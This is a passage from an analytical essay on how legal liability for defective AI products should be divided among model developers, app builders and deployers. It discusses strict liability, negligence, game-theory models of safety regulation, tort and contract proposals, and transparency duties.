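There are good reasons to prefer strict liability for AI, though the Directive's preamble goes too far in calling it the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technology. A victim can't easily find out what a developer knew or should have known. Strict liability also gives a developer less reason to avoid investigating its model, because it pays for a defect whether or not it looked for one, and finding the defect early can save it money. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues more broadly that the companies that make AI products should be responsible for them.

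These statutes all require a defect, a failure to take reasonable care or some comparable fault, so they largely avoid Ramakrishnan's worry that developers would withhold useful tools if they had to pay for every misuse. The same requirement makes them less strict than their names suggest. To decide whether a language model is defective, a court will usually have to ask whether its error rate was acceptable, whether a safer design was available and how people could be expected to use it. Negligence cases raise much the same questions. The AI LEAD Act requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for claims of careless design, but this requirement doesn't clearly extend to its strict liability claims.

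The rules on evidence may therefore help victims more than the label does. The tutoring app's customers could not discover on their own how often the model gives dangerous answers at each setting. They would learn this if a court ordered the developer to disclose its tests, and a presumption of defect would help them if the tests were missing. Legislators could add both rules to a negligence system without making anyone liable for a harm they had carefully tried to avoid.

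Strict liability is hardest to defend for small companies that build apps on other companies' models. The Directive makes them liable for defects in a model they can't examine, and their right to recover money from the developer may be worth little if their contract limits it. Insurance could cover the risk if insurers will sell it for these apps at a reasonable price. The Commission has to report on the Directive's costs and on the availability of insurance, but its first evaluation isn't due until December 2030.

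## Principles for dividing the duty to foresee

Writers on AI supply chains have suggested several reasons for a legislature to make a particular company pay for a defective AI product: the company controls the risk, knows about it, profits from it, has the means to deal with it, or can find it most cheaply. When one company builds and runs the whole product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, all of these reasons apply to it. When a clinic runs a service that a software firm built on a developer's model, different reasons can apply to different companies.

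### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) combines four principles for dividing responsibility. Under the control principle, the more an actor shapes how an AI system works, the more responsible it is for preventing harm. The foreseeability principle puts the duty on whoever can reasonably expect the harm. The benefit principle follows the "polluter pays" idea that those who profit from an activity should bear its costs. The capability principle bases responsibility on who has the expertise, money and technical access to act.

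He applies the scheme to the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. The provider trains a robust model and discloses its limits, the company that builds the system tests it for its purpose, and the organisation that uses it monitors the results. A hospital can foresee that doctors will rely too much on a diagnostic tool and can train them not to. The provider, not the hospital, can stop the underlying model from revealing personal data from its training set.

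Of the four principles, control is the easiest to apply when a failure has one clear source. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and proposes that whoever controls a layer should be responsible for failures in it. Under this proposal, the clinic would not be responsible for a model it cannot change, even if it were named as owner of the whole service. Control is harder to apply if the dosing error in the clinic's service came from the developer's model and the software firm's case notes together, with neither causing it alone. The principle can also reward a company for giving up control. Teichmann defends lighter duties for open-source developers because they can't manage what others do with their models, but this is true only after they release them.

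Knowledge of flaws and uses is usually divided. Reed and colleagues observe that users know the use best but may not know the flaws. Blaming only those who knew both the flaw and the use would excuse nearly everyone, which is one reason to ask what each company should have known. The maker of a system built for a single task can often know both. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers developed many of their policy tools with task-specific AI in mind, and that these tools carry assumptions about what AI systems are like.

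Benefit is a better basis for deciding who should help pay for a harm than for deciding who had a duty to foresee it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) gives an example in which a developer and a specialist firm agree to split their revenue 80 to 20. A pure benefit rule would charge the developer 80 percent of every loss, including one that the specialist caused by training the model on bad data. The principle works better as a reason for spending money on care. In one of Teichmann's examples, a bank that saves money by automating credit scoring should spend some of the savings on checking the results.

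Capability can mean the ability to act or the ability to pay, and the two often belong to different companies. A rich developer may be able to compensate an injured patient even if it could not have prevented the injury. Teichmann would also ask less of small companies. A start-up adapting an open model would document its limits and test its own narrow use, while the original developer would deal with faults in the model. That is reasonable if the original developer is large, but if it is a university research group, there may be nobody in the chain with the resources to fix the model.

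In doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the part that went wrong and who can fix it. This is sensible, but it gives foreseeability and benefit little influence in the cases where people disagree. It also doesn't settle how much effort a company should make, which depends partly on cost.

### What it costs to find a flaw

Suppose 1,000 companies have built products on the same model, and it confuses "weekly" and "daily" in all of them. The developer could find the flaw by spending $5 million on tests. Each deployer could find it for $50,000, but all 1,000 would spend $50 million in total to find the same flaw. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider, and at these prices it would be for any model with more than 100 deployers.

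Now suppose the flaw appears at only one clinic, whose leaflets use an abbreviation for "once weekly" that the model misreads. The clinic could find the flaw for $50,000 by testing the service on its own leaflets. The developer doesn't know which customer has a problem, so it would have to test all 1,000 settings. That would cost $50 million even if it could learn each customer's business for free.

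The clinic doesn't know in advance that it is the unlucky one, so other deployers have to check too. But each deployer knows whether a check is worthwhile. A florist whose chatbot recommends bouquets can skip it. If only 100 of the 1,000 deployers do anything dangerous, and only those 100 check, the checks will cost $5 million in total.

The amount of harm also matters. Suppose the flaw that affects everyone would cause an average of $20,000 of harm at each deployer, or $20 million in total. Under Learned Hand's formula, a deployer would not be negligent for declining to spend $50,000 to avoid a $20,000 loss. If only deployers had a duty to look, all 1,000 could act reasonably and still miss a flaw that the developer could have found for a quarter of the total harm. So small losses spread across many customers are a good reason to give the developer a duty, even though each customer knows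 its own business better.

These numbers are invented, and real companies seldom know beforehand whether a flaw is common or local, so developers and deployers both have to look for flaws. A deployer that discovers a common flaw can't repair the model and has little reason to tell the other 999 deployers. Requiring it to report the flaw to the developer would add almost no burden.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to do too little to reduce it.

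### How a duty on one company changes another's effort

A developer may do less if it knows that the law will make its customers do more. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do.

In the game, a regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue, and the developer then raises the model's safety from zero to some level. The specialist can raise it further or walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra bit of safety costs more than the last.

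In the simplest version, the revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, each does best by adding 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.5. Each company then receives 0.25, pays 0.0625 and earns about 0.19. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the developer's earnings would fall to 0.125, so the developer has no reason to stop investing.

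Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer then receives half of 0.4, or 0.20, and pays nothing, which is slightly better than 0.19. The specialist stays because it still earns 0.04. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

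| Minimum safety levels | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist alone reduces safety only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety but lets the developer leave most of the work to the specialist. Minimums for both companies can double safety and raise both companies' earnings. The companies would not reach this result voluntarily, because if the developer added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. A legal minimum prevents this, so each company can invest without worrying that the other will take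 advantage.

In the published version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), Laufer and colleagues add investment in performance. A rule is weak if it requires no more safety than the companies would have reached without it. They prove that a weak rule can backfire in every game of this type that meets three conditions: costs rise with the square of investment, the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule, and improving one doesn't make the other too much more expensive. The effect never occurs when the rule covers only the developer. They stress that these results are theoretical and do not measure the effects of any existing law.

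The result depends heavily on the assumption that the specialist can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. A restaurant can throw out bad fish, but a specialist can't easily repair a fault inside the model, although it can filter the model's replies. If the specialist couldn't meet the standard alone, it would walk away and the developer would lose the sale, so the developer would have a reason to keep investing. The game also leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which give real developers reasons to care about safety beyond their share of the revenue.

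In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot, and gets a different result. In this model, a weak minimum requirement for the firms changes nothing, while a strict one raises safety but may lead some firms not to use AI at all.

The two models differ in how a firm responds when the developer does less on safety. Laufer's specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, unless a rule forces it to do more. Tsoy's firms aim for a particular level of safety and make up any shortfall, so the developer gets no new benefit from a weak rule. Which model is more realistic probably varies by industry. A hospital with its own safety standards may behave like Tsoy's firms, while a small app maker with a fixed testing budget may be closer to Laufer's specialist.

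Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest too little in safety. Safer training benefits every firm that uses the model, but each firm negotiates its own fee and nobody arranges for them to pay jointly, so the developer can't collect the improvement's full value to them. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Both models still give some support to putting a safety duty on the developer. The EU AI Act puts most of its safety requirements for everyday uses on whoever builds the high-risk system. If those requirements turn out to be weaker than what careful firms already do, Laufer's result would be a reason to worry.

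### Making developers pay

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for putting much more of the burden on developers. It replies to Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who expected tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they were careful.

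A commentator writing for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thinks negligence is too narrow a test. He notes that after a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving an SUV justified the extra danger to other people. He likewise expects courts to check whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm even if it was careful, so it has to consider that question itself.

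This would avoid most of the dispute over what a developer could have foreseen. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous abilities, and would use punitive damages to cover disasters too large to insure. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts that companies might respond by eliminating small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore set punitive damages according to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

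The comparison with dynamite fits OpenAI's tests of its agents' hacking ability, because OpenAI chose the place, the time and the model, much as a blasting company would. It fits less well when a model gives a wrong dose in a clinic, because the developer did not choose the clinic. If the developer always paid the whole loss, the clinic would have less reason to hire a pharmacist to check the model's replies. Letting the developer recover money from careless deployers would restore some of that incentive, but courts would again have to decide who should have done what.

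### Leaving it to contracts

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues for relying less on tort law and more on contracts. He thinks companies that deal with each other should agree on how to divide foreseeable harms. AI systems acting for both sides would estimate the risks and negotiate the terms. A developer might cover millions of dollars of losses for a business that automates routine tasks, but accept much less of a hospital's risk. In return for joining the system, developers would be shielded from tort claims.

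Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, and thinks developers would at least have to publish basic information about a model's training, reliability, security and test results. He doesn't expect contracts to handle catastrophes, such as a pandemic accidentally caused by a company's AI research. As alternatives, he considers protecting developers that submit to a regulator or follow the industry's best practices.

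His system would be good at making companies predict harms. To set a price for hospital use, somebody has to estimate what could go wrong in a hospital, and the customer has to disclose that it is a hospital. OpenAI might have learned this way that FoloToy was putting its model into a teddy bear.

The weakness of relying on contracts is that many victims never signed one. A reader commenting on the essay objects that if a developer carelessly injures a stranger, a shield from tort claims leaves the stranger with the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it more easily. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide compensation for third parties, but companies would have little reason to be generous to people who couldn't sue them, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruiting tool or a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake. Contracts are much easier to defend as a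 way for companies to split the cost after the victim has been paid, which is roughly what the EU Product Liability Directive allows.

### The problem of many hands

If neither the developer nor the deployer should bear the whole duty to foresee, they have to share it. The usual objection is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and no one is held responsible.

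Suppose four companies will split any loss equally. A safety check would cost $30,000 and reduce the expected loss by $100,000. A single company facing the whole loss would pay for the check. But each of the four would save only $25,000, so none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost at $7,500 each if they knew about one another and could agree.

The parties in an AI supply chain often don't know about one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on the "accountability horizon", which limits how much of the chain a company can see beyond the businesses it has contracts with. For example, a clinic knows its software firm but may never have dealt with the model's developer. The same review cites a finding that guidelines for responsible AI often assume central control, which doesn't match the work engineers do in these chains.

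Dividing the duty works better when each company has its own task than when all four share every task equally. If the law assigned the check to one of the four companies and made that company pay the whole loss from skipping it, the company would spend the $30,000. The developer could be responsible for flaws that appear across many uses, anyone who fine-tunes the model for testing it before and after the change, and the deployer for testing it where people will use it. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers may know too little about the original model to manage the risks of changing it, which is a reason for its developer to keep some duties too.

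Some harms will still fall outside everyone's assigned tasks, especially those that arise only when two companies' work is combined. When that happens, joint liability at least protects the victim.

Assigning tasks badly can be as harmful as not assigning them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* objects that the person who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. Having an employee click "approve" is convenient for everyone else in the chain, but it prevents errors only if that employee has the time and information to catch them.

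### What deployers are told

Companies can divide the duty to foresee only if they pass on what they find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) finds that developers tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. But they reveal much less about their methods, involve outsiders too little, and say too little about whether the test questions also appeared in the training data. A software firm might therefore read that a model did well on a medical exam without knowing whether the model was trained on the questions.

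Wan and Klyman scored developers on transparency. Those that sell mainly to businesses scored above average, as did open developers and those that had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Business customers and regulators may be getting companies to disclose more, though companies that were already open may also have been more willing to sign the Code. Five of the companies scored belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they came out in the middle. Wan and Klyman suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

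The index does not measure what a particular customer learns. A hospital group with a large contract may get more information than the public, while a small firm that signs up with a credit card probably gets only what is on the website. Information is scarcer further down the chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that AI supply chains often have little documentation of the components they depend on. If the clinic doesn't know which model its chat service uses, it can't look up that model's known errors.

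A rule could require every supplier to name the model inside its product and pass on any warnings about it. The clinic would then learn that the model confuses weekly and daily doses. It might still ignore the warning, just as Nabla used Whisper despite OpenAI's advice, but it could no longer claim it had not been warned.
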